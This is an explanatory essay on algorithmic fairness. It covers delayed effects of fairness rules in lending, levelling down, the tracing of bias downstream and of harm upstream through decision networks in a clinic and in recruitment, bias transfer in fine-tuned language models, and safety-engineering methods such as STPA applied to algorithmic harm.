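At 50%, the rule does what its supporters hope. At 60%, the group still gains, but less than it would if the bank only maximised profit, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At 80%, the group's average score falls, which they call active harm. Active harm compares the group's outcome with what it would be if nobody got a loan, rather than with the outcome under profit maximisation. In this model, a bank that only maximises profit never causes active harm, provided it needs a higher chance of repayment to gain from a loan than the borrower does.

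Suppose the law requires a bank to lend to the same share of every group, and the bank already lends profitably to 80% of a large group. It can comply by turning away thousands of good customers from that group, or by raising its lending to a much smaller group to 80%, which adds a few dozen bad loans. The bad loans cost the bank less. This incentive is stronger when the group is smaller, so a rule of equal lending rates can be most dangerous for small minorities.

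Liu and colleagues also studied equality of opportunity, a rule that requires the bank to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay. Neither this rule nor the previous one is always safer. Equality of opportunity can also make the bank lend too much to the disadvantaged group. It can instead make the bank lend less to that group than it would for profit, if the bank's usual threshold already reaches a larger share of that group's good payers than of the other group's.

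They then ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with a population that was 18% Black and 82% White. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal lending rates lowered the Black group's average score. Equality of opportunity and plain profit-seeking changed it by about the same amount, and neither lowered it. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent more cautiously to everyone, and none of the three policies lowered the group's average. Whether a fairness rule harms a group can therefore depend on the bank's costs.

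The finding depends on what counts as being worse off. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) notes that Liu and colleagues use the credit score as a proxy for financial well-being. Someone who borrows for an urgent operation and then defaults may still be glad she got the loan. The model also covers only one round of lending and assumes the bank knows how likely people are to repay. If the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, it lends that group too little, and a fairness rule is more likely to help.

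In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) used the same kind of credit data to compare a fairness rule that equalizes rejection rates with one that minimizes the rejection rate of the worst-off group. Under both rules, the lender lowered its threshold for Black applicants. Under the equalizing rule, it also raised the threshold for White applicants, from about 600 to 700 once fairness had a weight of around 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the other rule hardly changed that threshold.

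The second aim could even pay for itself. In three simulations with different rewards for repayment, a lender that ignored fairness did worse in the next round than one that lowered the Black threshold from about 655 to 620, 580 or 550, depending on the reward. Black applicants who repaid came back as better customers, and the rejection rate of the worst-off group was no higher. In the one setting where Valdrighi and colleagues report the lender's later losses under the equality rule, it did best by ignoring fairness, because it lost too much good business from White applicants. (They assumed that a rejection costs an applicant 50 points, where Liu and colleagues had assumed no cost.)

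In one of their simulations, repayment added nothing to a score and default took away 150 points. As the lender approved more Black applicants who were likely to default, the group's average chance of repaying fell. But the lender's accuracy rose in the next round, because it correctly rejected people whose credit its own loans had ruined. An auditor who looked only at accuracy and rejection rates would have recorded an improvement on both.

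The impossibility results take base rates as given, so they may not apply when feedback changes those rates. Valdrighi and colleagues cite 2024 work by Somerstep, Ritov and Sun that found the conflict between common fairness measures can disappear once decisions change the people they apply to. Feedback can also widen a recorded difference. Liu and colleagues cite research on predictive policing in which the police watch high-crime neighbourhoods more closely and so record still more crime there.

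### Levelling down

Raising the cutoff for White applicants does not in itself help Black applicants, at least if the bank has enough money to lend to everyone who qualifies. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use the term "levelling down" for closing the gap between two groups by making the better-off group worse off without benefiting the other.

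Their example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients. Suppose it catches 80 of every 100 future cancers in White patients and 60 of every 100 in Black patients. The hospital first moves some of the Black patients the system was least sure about from low to high risk. The system now catches 70 of every 100 cancers in Black patients, but it also leads to more unnecessary scans, and any further change would cause more false alarms than the hospital can accept. The hospital can close the remaining gap of 10 by moving some White patients from high to low risk until the system catches only 70 of every 100 of their cancers as well. The system then misses ten more of every 100 cancers in White patients, without helping any Black patients.

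Software can automatically take the second step, which no sensible doctor would take. A rule that two groups must have equal detection rates doesn't specify what the rate should be, and zero for both would satisfy it. Developers usually pick the most accurate model that meets the rule. Changing the predictions the model is least sure of reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these. Raising the rate for Black patients to 80 would mean overriding more confident predictions, which would reduce accuracy more, so the shared rate ends up somewhere in the middle.

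To test this in practice, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They tried three fairness measures on the Fairlearn example, with small changes such as allowing a more detailed model. Each time, the worse-off group's rate rose and the better-off group's rate fell. The same happened with women and men in the IBM example, which used German credit data. They also cite an image recognition study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods lowered the average detection rate of every group. Developers can easily miss such losses because fairness reports tend to give only the gap between groups. In the cancer example, the gap falls from 20 to 10 to 0, which looks like steady progress.

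Philosophers had this argument about equality long before it involved software. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) retells a case from Harry Frankfurt in which ten people each need five units of medicine to survive, but there are only 40 units. If each person got four units, all ten would die, while unequal shares could save eight. Some egalitarians, such as Larry Temkin and G. A. Cohen, reply that justice still means equality, even when it requires levelling down, and that other values may then outweigh justice.

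Hertweck and colleagues defend fairness measures in another way. Every real system departs from the ideal distribution, whatever that ideal is, and they see the measures as a way to check whether these departures harm some groups more than others. This is a good reason to measure the gap in cancer detection, since the gap shows whose cancers the system tends to miss, but it hardly seems a reason to close the gap by missing more cancers.

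Mittelstadt and colleagues call a loss to a better-off group "levelling down" only when it does not help the other groups. If the hospital can afford only 200 follow-up scans, the scans that White patients lose may go to Black patients, and the hospital has to choose between them. If it has scans to spare, ten people go undiagnosed and no one else benefits.

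## Following a bias downstream

A fault in one step of a decision process hurts people only if it reaches them. Several steps usually come in between, and at any of them someone may catch the fault or pass it on. The Umeå group's Information Flow Methodology is a procedure for working out where a bias could go.

### Sites, channels and networks

The method represents a decision process as a network of sites and channels. A site is a state of information, such as an application form or a shortlist. A channel is a step that turns the information at one or more sites into information at others. A channel can be a calculation or a person's judgement, and the method treats both the same way. Aequitas, the EU research project that supported the work, compares the network to a river, with information flowing from upstream sites to downstream ones.

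In their 2026 paper, Brännström and colleagues define a network formally as

N = ⟨S, C, T_S, T_C, 𝒯, ℛ⟩

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | the set of sites |
| C | the set of channels |
| T_S, T_C | functions that give each site and each channel a type, such as "list" or "filter" |
| 𝒯 | the system of types, including which types are special cases of others |
| ℛ | rules for inferring properties of the network from the types |

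In a valid network, each site is the output of at most one channel, and no channel's output feeds back into a channel upstream of it. Such a network is a directed acyclic graph. Because it has no loops, every trace along its arrows eventually ends.

Real organisations are full of loops, as when people talk back and forth or this year's results become next year's training data. In 2023, Brännström and colleagues chose not to model these loops directly. In their model, a whole conversation between a doctor and a nurse can be one channel, which records only what they knew before and after it. Training data count as an input, so the results of earlier decisions can enter the network as a separate site.

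A network can also contain other networks. An auditor can draw a vendor's software in detail, then reduce that drawing to a single channel in a drawing of an employer's hiring process. She can also expand any channel to show the steps inside it.

To check for missing inputs, the 2023 paper suggests describing each channel in a sentence that contains the word "by". At the clinic, for example, the program produces a list of phone numbers to text *by* comparing each patient's record with a list of permitted country codes. If the sentence is hard to finish, the drawing probably lacks information that the step uses.

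### The tracing rule

Downstream tracing then works as follows:

1. Take each channel in turn and ask what could go systematically wrong in a step of that kind.
2. Where something could, mark the channel's output as possibly biased.
3. Mark every later channel that uses a marked site, along with that channel's own output, and repeat.
4. End a path where nobody uses the information any further, or where a later step controls the bias.
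5. Check which of the remaining paths lead to an outcome for a person.

The clinic's reminder process might look like this:

| Channel | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionist registers the patient | What the patient tells her | Patient record |
| Program selects numbers | Patient record, permitted country codes | Send list |
| Program sends texts | Send list, this month's diary | Reminders |
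| Accountant checks the phone bill | Send list | Payment to the phone company |
| Patient comes or stays away | Reminders | Attendance record |
| Software fills next month's slots | Attendance record | Next month's diary |

Suppose the program wrongly drops the 40 foreign numbers when it selects whom to text. The biased send list makes the phone bill slightly too low, but the bill doesn't affect what happens to patients. The list also determines who gets a reminder, which affects the attendance record that the scheduling software uses. If the software gives worse slots to people who have missed appointments, a patient whose number was dropped can miss an appointment for lack of a reminder and then get a worse slot for the next one.

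A nurse could break this path by phoning every patient in the diary whose reminder has no delivery receipt, but a control ends a path only if it works. Brännström and colleagues apply this condition to the recruitment company in their 2025 study, where the matching tool strips gendered language from CVs. They treat that path as closed only if the stripping is effective.

In the clinic's network, the rule marks every channel except the receptionist's, because almost everything depends on the send list in some way. The rule also doesn't distinguish a path that affects one patient a year from one that affects hundreds.

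### Possible bias and actual bias

The clinic's diagram would look the same if the program selected every number correctly. Brännström and colleagues stressed in 2025 that structure alone can show only which biases are possible. Finding out which of them exist requires data.

According to the 2023 paper, the ideal test data include, for every case, the output of each step, the correct answer for that step, and the subgroups the person belongs to. An auditor can then make a confusion matrix for each subgroup after each step and see where the subgroups' results begin to differ.

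The paper's hypothetical hiring system shows why it helps to look at several steps together. A first filter selects applicants by fixed rules that ignore protected characteristics such as gender. The employer then makes a shortlist and holds interviews. A proposed second filter, placed just before the shortlist, would learn from the employer's past choices. Applicants who pass the first filter have similar qualifications, so the employer's preferences among them may be based largely on protected characteristics. The second filter would learn and apply those preferences, and the employer would then apply them again.

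Suppose the employer used to shortlist 20% of the men and 10% of the women who reached this stage. If the filter passes people at those rates, and the employer then shortlists those who pass at the same rates, 4% of the men and 1% of the women are shortlisted. Men used to be twice as likely as women to be shortlisted, and now they are four times as likely.

To test such a system, Brännström and colleagues suggest sending some randomly chosen applicants through every step, even if a filter rejects them, and recording whom the employer would hire. The test is expensive, and it has a flaw they only partly address. They accept that "would be hired" is only a proxy for "suits the job". If the employer is prejudiced against women, a filter that rejects women will look accurate.

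### A municipality considers a recruitment tool

In the 2026 paper, assessors applied the method to the municipality that was considering a chat-based recruitment tool. They first studied the tool, then the municipality's existing hiring process, and finally several ways of combining them. To study the tool, they used the vendor's documentation, a live demonstration and four interviews, two with vendor employees and two with municipal employees who had come across the tool as candidates at another organisation. To study the hiring process, they read the internal guidelines and interviewed ten people, including recruiters, technical staff and hiring managers.

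The tool's chat module asks questions and records the answers without evaluating them. A translation step puts each answer into a standard form, and a scoring model made for that type of question scores it. The tool adds up the weighted scores and ranks the candidates.

From this structure, Brännström and colleagues judged that the scoring models had little room to discriminate. Each model receives one answer and nothing else about the candidate, and the translation removes some differences in grammar and spelling. A fault in one model also affects only one part of the total. If one of ten equally weighted questions underrates a group by 10 points, the group's final score is too low by 1 point. (If all ten models share the fault, it is too low by the full 10.)

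The vendor's bias tests supported this judgement, but they covered only the most used models. Human assessors did some of the scoring, and they read whole interviews, so the safeguards built into scoring each answer separately largely did not apply to them. The system recorded who had scored each candidate, but neither recruiters nor candidates received this information. Candidates knew that an AI would interview and evaluate them, but not that a person might score them.

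Recruiters are supposed to catch such problems. To judge whether they can, Brännström and colleagues look at the information recruiters have, the options open to them, and the rules and mandate they work under. Here the recruiters lacked relevant information and could not edit scores. When there are many applicants, they may not have time to read the answers either. It would be optimistic to assume that their oversight stops the bias.

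The municipality fills many of its jobs through a high-volume process. Candidates record a video interview, recruiters score it, and the recruiters then sort people into suitable vacancies using these records. The assessors compared three ways of adding the tool:

| Use of the tool | What happens | How far a bias in the scores could travel |
|---|---|---|
| Soft pre-filter | The tool screens applicants before the video interview, and recruiters never use the scores again | To the decision about who reaches the video interview |
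| Double evaluation | Recruiters see the tool's score beside their own, with no rule for combining them | Through recruiters' judgement to the sorting and the final choice |
| Replacement | The tool replaces the video interview and produces the shortlist | All the way to the final choice |

Brännström and colleagues consider the first option the safest, because discarding the scores limits their effect. They seem right about that, but a little too optimistic about what happens to the candidates. Anyone who meets all the formal requirements passes automatically, and a strong score can save some borderline applicants. Suppose there are 100 borderline men and 100 equally good borderline women, and the tool saves 40 of the men and 20 of the women. Even if the later steps are fair, they cannot bring back the 20 other women who would have passed if the tool had saved women at the same rate as men.

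In the second option, bias may not spread as far but may be harder to find. If a recruiter gives a candidate a lower mark after seeing the tool's score, the record may show only her own mark. The third option leaves a clearer record but removes much of the context a recruiter would need to challenge the list. It also removes the video interview, in which recruiters gave a lot of weight to how people looked and spoke. This eliminates one possible source of bias but leaves another unchecked, and the diagrams can't show which of the two is worse.

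The assessment took place before the municipality deployed the tool, so it could only forecast possible effects. Interviews at the municipality three months later suggested that the assessment had been useful. Managers had used the report in planning, and the municipality had introduced new checkpoints and documentation routines. Participants described the process as demanding but constructive.

These reactions are encouraging, but they concern how the organisation works, and nobody reported whether candidates were treated more fairly. Confidentiality also prevented the researchers from citing the documents and interviews behind the diagrams. The auditing firm that Brännström co-owns received no payment for the research itself, but an evaluation by someone without a stake in the firm would be more convincing.

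### Does bias in a part predict bias in use?

Experiments on language models have tested how much bias passes from one stage of training to the next. Developers first train a model on a very large amount of general text (pre-training) and can then train it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task (fine-tuning). Many researchers had warned that stereotypes from pre-training would carry over into fine-tuning.

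Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this idea on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They use "bias" to mean statistical associations that harm marginalised groups. They fine-tuned the model for two tasks: recognising people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed, and detecting toxic comments among almost 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

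For the first task, they measured how strongly the pre-trained model linked an occupation y with the pronoun "she":

b(y) = log[p(she, y) / p(she)] − log[p(he, y) / p(he)]

Here p(she, y) is the probability that the model gives to a sentence such as "she is a nurse", and p(she) is the probability when the occupation is hidden. A value of zero means that the occupation makes neither pronoun more likely. For the fine-tuned model, they compared how often it recognised the occupation correctly:

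r(y) = share of "she" biographies in y recognised ÷ share of "he" biographies in y recognised

The dataset did not record how people described their own gender, so the comparison is between biographies that originally used "she" and those that used "he". The researchers then added random noise to the pre-trained model, applied a stereotype-removal method at different strengths, and in one version skipped pre-training altogether. If the stereotypes carried over, changing b should have changed r.

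The correction hardly reduced the bias. However strongly the researchers applied it, the model remained about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a "he" biography as from a "she" biography. In the toxicity task, adding noise or skipping pre-training slightly reduced the typical bias, but not the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing the word "gay".

Yet before any interference, the two measures had been related. Occupations that the pre-trained model linked with "she" tended to be ones where the fine-tuned model did relatively well on "she" biographies (a correlation of 0.43). For the toxicity task the correlation was 0.59. Steed and colleagues therefore used regression to separate the influence of the pre-trained model from that of the fine-tuning data:

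| Change | Associated change in the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained model's link between an occupation and "she" falls by 0.3 | r rises by 0.5% |
| Share of "she" biographies in an occupation rises by 10% | r rises by 6.5% |
| Pre-trained model's negative associations with an identity term rise by 0.1 | False alarms rise by 3.7% |
| Share of toxic comments among those mentioning the term rises by 10% | False alarms rise by 6.3% |

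The original correlation probably arose because both sets of text come from the same culture. Nurses are probably called "she" more often than "he" in both Wikipedia articles and online biographies. The stereotype could therefore reach the finished system through either set of text, and removing it from one would leave it in the other. An auditor who measured the pre-trained model could predict some of the later bias and still be wrong about where it came from.

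Balancing the fine-tuning data, the obvious remedy, barely changed the pattern of errors. When Steed and colleagues removed biographies until each occupation had as many with "she" as with "he", the new pattern had a correlation of 0.94 with the original. Changing the data in such ways sometimes helped, but only in models without pre-training. So pre-training did matter, but in a way that the measure b did not capture.

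Other experiments from the same period had mixed results. Steed and colleagues cite Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021), who studied older systems such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed string of numbers. Bias measured in those numbers did not reliably match bias in the tasks that used them. Jin and Barbieri (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that reducing bias in a model before others fine-tune it showed promise as an efficient remedy. Salman, Jain and colleagues found that a pre-trained model's biases can survive even when developers remove the bias from the data for the new task. Their examples included models pre-trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

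A bias in one part of a system sometimes carries over to the finished system, and how much carries over can depend on how researchers measure bias. Anyone who wants to know whether the finished system is biased has to test it directly.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to present-day chatbots. A recruiter who asks a chatbot to sort CVs adds no training data, so the dataset that explained most of the bias in Steed's experiment is missing. The developer's pre-training and later tuning may matter more. More recently, Mire and colleagues found that reward models give low scores to texts in African American Language. But a reward model is only one part of a chatbot's training, so it remains unclear how much worse a finished chatbot treats people who write in that dialect.

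### Which harms people expect from which biases

A bias that reaches the final decision may still do different kinds of harm in different places. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, asked people to anticipate these harms. They used five kinds of bias from the research literature, which they define by cause:

| Kind of bias | Cause |
|---|---|
| Representation | The data leave out part of the population |
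| Measurement | A proxy captures the real quantity badly |
| Algorithmic | The model's design produces uneven errors |
| Evaluation | The test data or measures are unsuitable |
| Deployment | People use the system in a setting it was not made for |

Some of these biases would not count as deviations from a declared function. For example, an algorithm that accurately predicts medical costs has a measurement bias in this sense if a hospital uses it to find the sickest patients.

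The researchers combined the five biases with two settings, medical diagnosis and hiring, and four roles in each setting, such as patient or developer. This gave 40 short scenarios. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, 251 students, mostly in computer science and other technical subjects, each read two scenarios and chose up to two likely harms from a list. ChatGPT answered the same questions, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'.

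For patients, worse health was the most common answer, or tied for most common, under all five biases, with 47% to 80% of respondents choosing it. For job applicants, the answers centred on lost opportunities. The setting therefore seems to have shaped people's expectations more than the kind of bias did.

To check whether the kind of bias mattered, Tantalaki and colleagues ran a separate statistical test for each of the eight combinations of setting and role. Only one test gave strong evidence that it did (p = 0.001). In that test, which concerned groups of marginalised patients, 79% of respondents linked bad proxies with stereotyping. Four more combinations had p-values between 0.07 and 0.10 and counted as positive only because the researchers set a generous threshold of 0.10. With eight tests at that threshold, about one would pass by chance.

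Tantalaki and colleagues present these results as exploratory, and they had only about 16 responses per scenario. Some students also selected "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios that contained no violence. The researchers say their method records what people perceive and doesn't establish that a bias causes a harm. A development team could use it to list harms to look for, but would still have to check whether they occur.

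### Tools that pass a bias audit

Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that we can learn much about harm from statistical tests of algorithms. He thinks an algorithm's statistical properties tend to have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

His main example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent test of whether its product can predict job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, a tool that analyses video interviews, the same video scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face.

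A hiring tool that gave out random scores would pass an audit that compared the average scores of men and women, or of black and white applicants. Narayanan argues that it would still harm candidates, because it is demeaning to have to perform for a machine and guess what might earn a good score. Employers mostly use automated hiring tools for poorly paid work in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the engineers who build them, so the harm falls mainly on people with lower incomes. A fairness test of a single tool can't detect this, because it compares the tool's candidates only with one another, not with people who never had to face it.

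He makes a similar point about COMPAS, the tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Even if it had produced equal error rates for black and white defendants, people could still object to a state that locks them up for crimes they have not committed.

He argues from examples and doesn't measure how closely statistics and outcomes are related in general. They sometimes are closely related. Doctors did little to correct the care-management algorithm's scores, for example, so the bias in the scores was a good guide to who missed out. A statistical test is probably most informative when a score leads almost automatically to an outcome, and least informative when several people interpret it first.

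Narayanan also accepts that some problems were in the algorithm and that public pressure helped. Amazon abandoned a CV screener with a gender bias, and British police changed a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He would keep fairness measures as warning signs that a wider process may be discriminatory, but he objects to treating them as targets.

### Harms with no deviation behind them

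If Retorio's declared function was to assess candidates' personalities, giving extra points for a bookshelf is a bias, and an auditor could trace those points to the shortlist. She could not trace the humiliation of performing for a machine to a bias, because the tool causes it by doing what its maker says it does.

The municipality's old process could harm people in the same way without any AI. The municipality recruits for services such as elderly care, from a public whose education and fluency vary widely. Suppose its guidelines tell recruiters to score how clearly candidates speak on video, and the recruiters do so consistently. They may reject someone with a strong accent who would have been an excellent carer, even though they followed the guidelines.

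Tantalaki and colleagues' scenarios also miss such cases, because each one starts with a bias. At the clinic, an auditor who traces the effects of the faulty selection of numbers will find the 40 patients with foreign phones. She won't find the 50 patients without phones this way, because in their case every channel does what the clinic declared and she has nothing to mark. She will find them only if she starts with the people who missed their appointments and asks why.

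## Tracing a harm upstream

Of the clinic's 50 patients without phones, 15 missed their appointments after the switch to texts, and about 5 would have missed them with letters. Upstream tracing starts from a fact like this and works back to the decisions behind it. Brännström and colleagues described the idea briefly in 2025. Written out as a procedure, it has six steps:

1. Name an outcome and the subgroup that suffers it.
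2. Find the last decision before the outcome.
3. List the information that went into this decision, find the earlier decisions that produced the information, and repeat.
4. Look for the subgroup along the way. Where the process records who belongs to it, or holds a proxy for it, check whether a later decision uses that record.
5. Note any step that should reduce the harm, and whether anyone has checked that it works.
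6. Mark each place where the path meets a bias that downstream tracing has found.

At the clinic, the patient made the last decision herself, without a reminder because she was not on the send list. The program builds that list from the mobile numbers in patients' records, so it uses an empty phone field as a proxy for the subgroup. No later step makes up for this, since nobody writes to these patients or calls a relative. Tracing the harm upstream finds no bias, because every step did what the clinic had declared, but it leads to the clinic's decision to stop posting letters, which the clinic could reverse.

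Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, define the two directions in the same notation. For sites a and b in a network,

↓(a) = a and every site that depends on a

↑(b) = b and every site that b depends on

π(a, b) = ↓(a) ∩ ↑(b)

The last line gives the path from a to b, which is empty if b does not depend on a. If a is the patient record and b is the attendance record, the path consists of the patient record, the send list, the reminders and the attendance record. It leaves out the payment to the phone company, which depends on the patient record but doesn't affect attendance, and this month's diary, which affects attendance but doesn't depend on the patient record.

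### A recruitment company and four possible harms

The 2025 study of a recruitment company gives a real example of such a trace. A client describes a vacancy, and a recruiter writes the job description with an AI tool that also checks the wording for bias. She collects candidates from the company's matching tool, her own searches of its database and sites such as LinkedIn. She then filters the combined list, phones the most promising people, interviews some of them and sends a final list to the client, who chooses.

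Brännström and colleagues learned this from two recruiters and a developer. Two researchers attended the three interviews and sketched the flow of information independently, then combined their sketches. Since they spoke to no candidates, they had no actual harm to start from. They listed four outcomes that could be discriminatory and looked for paths that might lead to them:

| | Outcome | Path through the matching tool | Path through people |
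|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | Too few people of one gender on the final list, despite equal qualifications | Closed, if the tool really removes gendered language | Open |
| O2 | Rejection of people with unusual careers | Closed, because the tool ignores dates and gaps | Open |
| O3 | A penalty for non-native speakers, or for lesser-known schools and employers | Closed, because the tool does not extract the names of schools or employers | Open |
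| O4 | Preference for candidates from certain regions | Open, through the distance rule | None named |

The tool extracts features from each CV and from the vacancy and compares them in two ways. A language model scores how similar they are in meaning, and fixed rules compare items such as skills. The tool then multiplies the weighted sum of the two scores by a factor for distance and shows the recruiter the highest-scoring candidates.

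Gender could affect either comparison. A language model may have learned to associate some occupations with men, but the tool strips gendered language from both texts before the model processes them. The fixed rules could penalise gaps in employment, which parental leave makes more common among women. According to the interviews, however, the tool doesn't record dates or durations, so it can't penalise gaps.

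The second closure is more secure than the first. It holds as long as the dates stay out of the extracted profile, which anyone with access can check. The first depends on the stripping working, which nobody had tested on data. Brännström and colleagues also accept that other proxies for gender could survive the stripping, provided someone can show the path. Job titles look like a possible proxy, because the tool keeps them, the language model compares them, and men and women who do similar office work may have different titles. "Closed" is therefore best read here as meaning that no open path was found.

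The reasoning about non-native speakers has a larger gap. Leaving out the names of schools and employers protects candidates who come from unfamiliar institutions, but O3 also covers candidates whose CVs are worded unusually. If the extraction step misses a skill because of how the candidate described it, the comparison won't include that skill.

The distance path stayed open because nothing on it reduces the effect. Suppose the adjustment multiplies a candidate's score by 1 if they live nearby and by 0.7 if they live far away. A distant candidate who scored 80 drops to 56 and ranks below a nearby candidate who scored 60. The recruiter sees the ranking without the scores, so she cannot tell that the distant candidate was the better match. In their step-by-step review of the tool, Brännström and colleagues had already noted that this adjustment was opaque and rested on a subjective rule of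 thumb. Starting from the outcome showed whom the adjustment could hurt, even though the developers had added it deliberately and it worked as intended.

Three paths remained open in all:

- I1: a biased client makes the final choice.
- I2: a recruiter forms a biased picture of what the client wants, and uses it in every later filter.
- I3: the distance rule moves candidates down the list.

The first two can each lead to O1, O2 or O3, and the third leads to O4. The company had three safeguards against biased language, one for writing job descriptions and two in the matching tool. None of them affected what a recruiter or client privately thought of a candidate.

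Besides dropping, adapting or testing the distance rule, the researchers recommended showing recruiters the tool's sub-scores and introducing gender equality guidelines backed by logs or monitoring. They think the recruiter's first filter deserves particular attention. They suspect that this step and the client's choice affect the result most because they are the least structured, and so combine "high decision weight and low accountability".

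The company's staff found the model accurate and planned to use it for training. This is good evidence that the researchers drew the process correctly, but it does little to establish the harms, which only candidates could have confirmed.

### The two directions compared

| | Downstream tracing | Upstream tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | A step that could deviate from its function | A bad outcome for a subgroup |
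| Asks | Whom could this deviation reach? | Which decisions contributed to this? |
| Stops when | Nobody uses the information further, or a control works | The path reaches an input from outside the process, or a decision that nobody in it can change |
| Finds | Biases that have not hurt anyone yet | Harm from deliberate features, missing steps and combinations of decisions |
| Misses | Harm with no deviation behind it | Biases that lead to no listed outcome, and harms that nobody thought to list |
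| At the clinic | The 40 patients with foreign numbers | The 50 patients without phones |

Upstream tracing can be done before anyone has been hurt, as at the recruitment company, but it then covers only the outcomes someone has listed. The outcomes listed there, O1 to O4, are familiar kinds of discrimination. A candidate might have mentioned something else, such as hearing nothing for months after registering in the database.

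A bias is still only a possible cause of a harm, even when tracing the bias forward and the harm back connects the two. The clinic's foreign-number fault could have led to a patient's missed appointment, but she may have missed it because her child was ill.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

Safety engineers have long had to explain disasters in which every part worked. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft lost in 1999. During descent, its legs unfolded as planned. Sensors in the feet picked up the vibration and, as their specification allowed, sent a brief signal to the computer. The computer, also as specified, treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines. The lander then hit the surface at about 80 km/h.

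*STAMP Intro* (2019) describes a car whose software disabled it if it moved while the engine was off, which makes sense if someone is towing it away. Rental cars on a ferry also move with their engines off, so the software disabled them and drivers could not get them off the boat at the port. The same slides distinguish systems that are unreliable but safe from systems that are reliable but unsafe, which is close to the difference between bias without harm and harm without bias.

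In an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts consider how each component could fail and trace the consequences forward. It resembles downstream tracing and has the same limitation. Nancy Leveson's *STPA Handbook* presents an alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which assumes that accidents can also come from unsafe interactions between components that have not failed. Electronic Design's *Why current safety analysis methods fail at covering lethal system designs* explains that the theory behind STPA treats safety as a problem of control rather than of preventing failures.

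STPA has four steps. Applied to the recruitment company, they might go like this:

1. *Define the purpose.* Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the boundary of the system. One loss is that a qualified person misses a job because of her address. The hazard is a shortlist that leaves out qualified people from certain districts.
2. *Draw the control structure.* A controller is a person, organisation or program that acts on something else, and feedback is what comes back to it. Developers set the distance factor, the tool determines which names recruiters see, and recruiters decide whom to call. Suppose recruiters report back on the people they called, but nobody reports on those whom the tool ranked low.
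3. *Identify unsafe control actions.* An action can be unsafe because a controller takes it, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or too short a time. Here the tool applies the distance factor to a job that people can do from home.
4. *Identify loss scenarios.* Analysts ask how the unsafe action could come about. The developers may believe that all the jobs are on site, and since they get no feedback about low-ranked candidates, they never learn otherwise.

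The analysis ends with requirements, such as a rule that the tool must ignore distance for remote jobs. None of the steps requires a component to have failed. Analysts use STPA to look for accidents before they happen, and Thomas's 2020 *STPA Introduction* pairs it with a method called CAST for accidents that have already occurred. A trace that begins with patients who have already missed appointments is therefore closer to CAST.

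The car industry has a standard for hazards of this kind, ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers dangers that remain when nothing malfunctions. These arise when the specification doesn't cover a situation, or when the technology performs too poorly in some conditions, such as when low sun dazzles a camera. The standard also covers misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. Dangers from malfunctioning electronics fall under a separate standard, ISO 26262. To apply ISO 21448, engineers look for conditions that trigger a hazard, improve the design for those they know about, and test widely to find others, until the remaining risk is acceptable.

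Harm to subgroups can have similar causes. The clinic's specification doesn't cover patients without phones, and speech recognition can perform too poorly for people with a particular accent. But a carmaker could meet a limit on total collisions even if its cameras detect wheelchair users less reliably than other pedestrians, and its engineers could miss the problem unless they test for wheelchair users separately.

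### Hazard analysis for algorithmic harm

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to algorithmic harm. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) reports that preliminary discussions with people who work on machine learning suggested that both STPA and FMEA could be adapted to social and ethical risks.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three AI systems: a Dutch warning system for blood infections in premature babies, a Canadian program that adjusts insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They had to expand the list of losses to include privacy, comfort and diversity as well as injury, and to allow for the same software playing different parts in the control structure. For example, a doctor controls the infection-warning software if she is free to ignore its alerts, but the software in effect controls her if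 the hospital requires her to act on every one.

Suppose an alert contributes to a wrong diagnosis. Rismani and colleagues trace the error to three places where control may have been inadequate. The training data may have lacked some condition found at this hospital, the model may have learned badly, or the doctor may have misunderstood the alert. A test of the model alone could show acceptable accuracy and miss the doctor's misunderstanding. Rismani and colleagues also found that teams building models often had no way to send feedback to the teams that had collected the data.

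The lead author carried out all three analyses. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts' values and assumptions affect the result, and they suggest having several different people do the analysis and comparing their lists. None of the three studies tested whether the analysis reduced harm, so they mainly show that the method can be used on such systems.

*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) adapts an older safety method to recruitment. Analysts model the process, look for fairness hazards at each step, rate their impact and likelihood, and plan changes. The researchers applied the method at a private machinery company and a public university, and found hazards in up to 27% of the process elements. Staff confirmed that the hazards were relevant and that most of the proposed changes were appropriate, but said circumstances might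 prevent some of the changes. In an earlier trial with twelve academics, one participant asked how they could detect biases they didn't know about.

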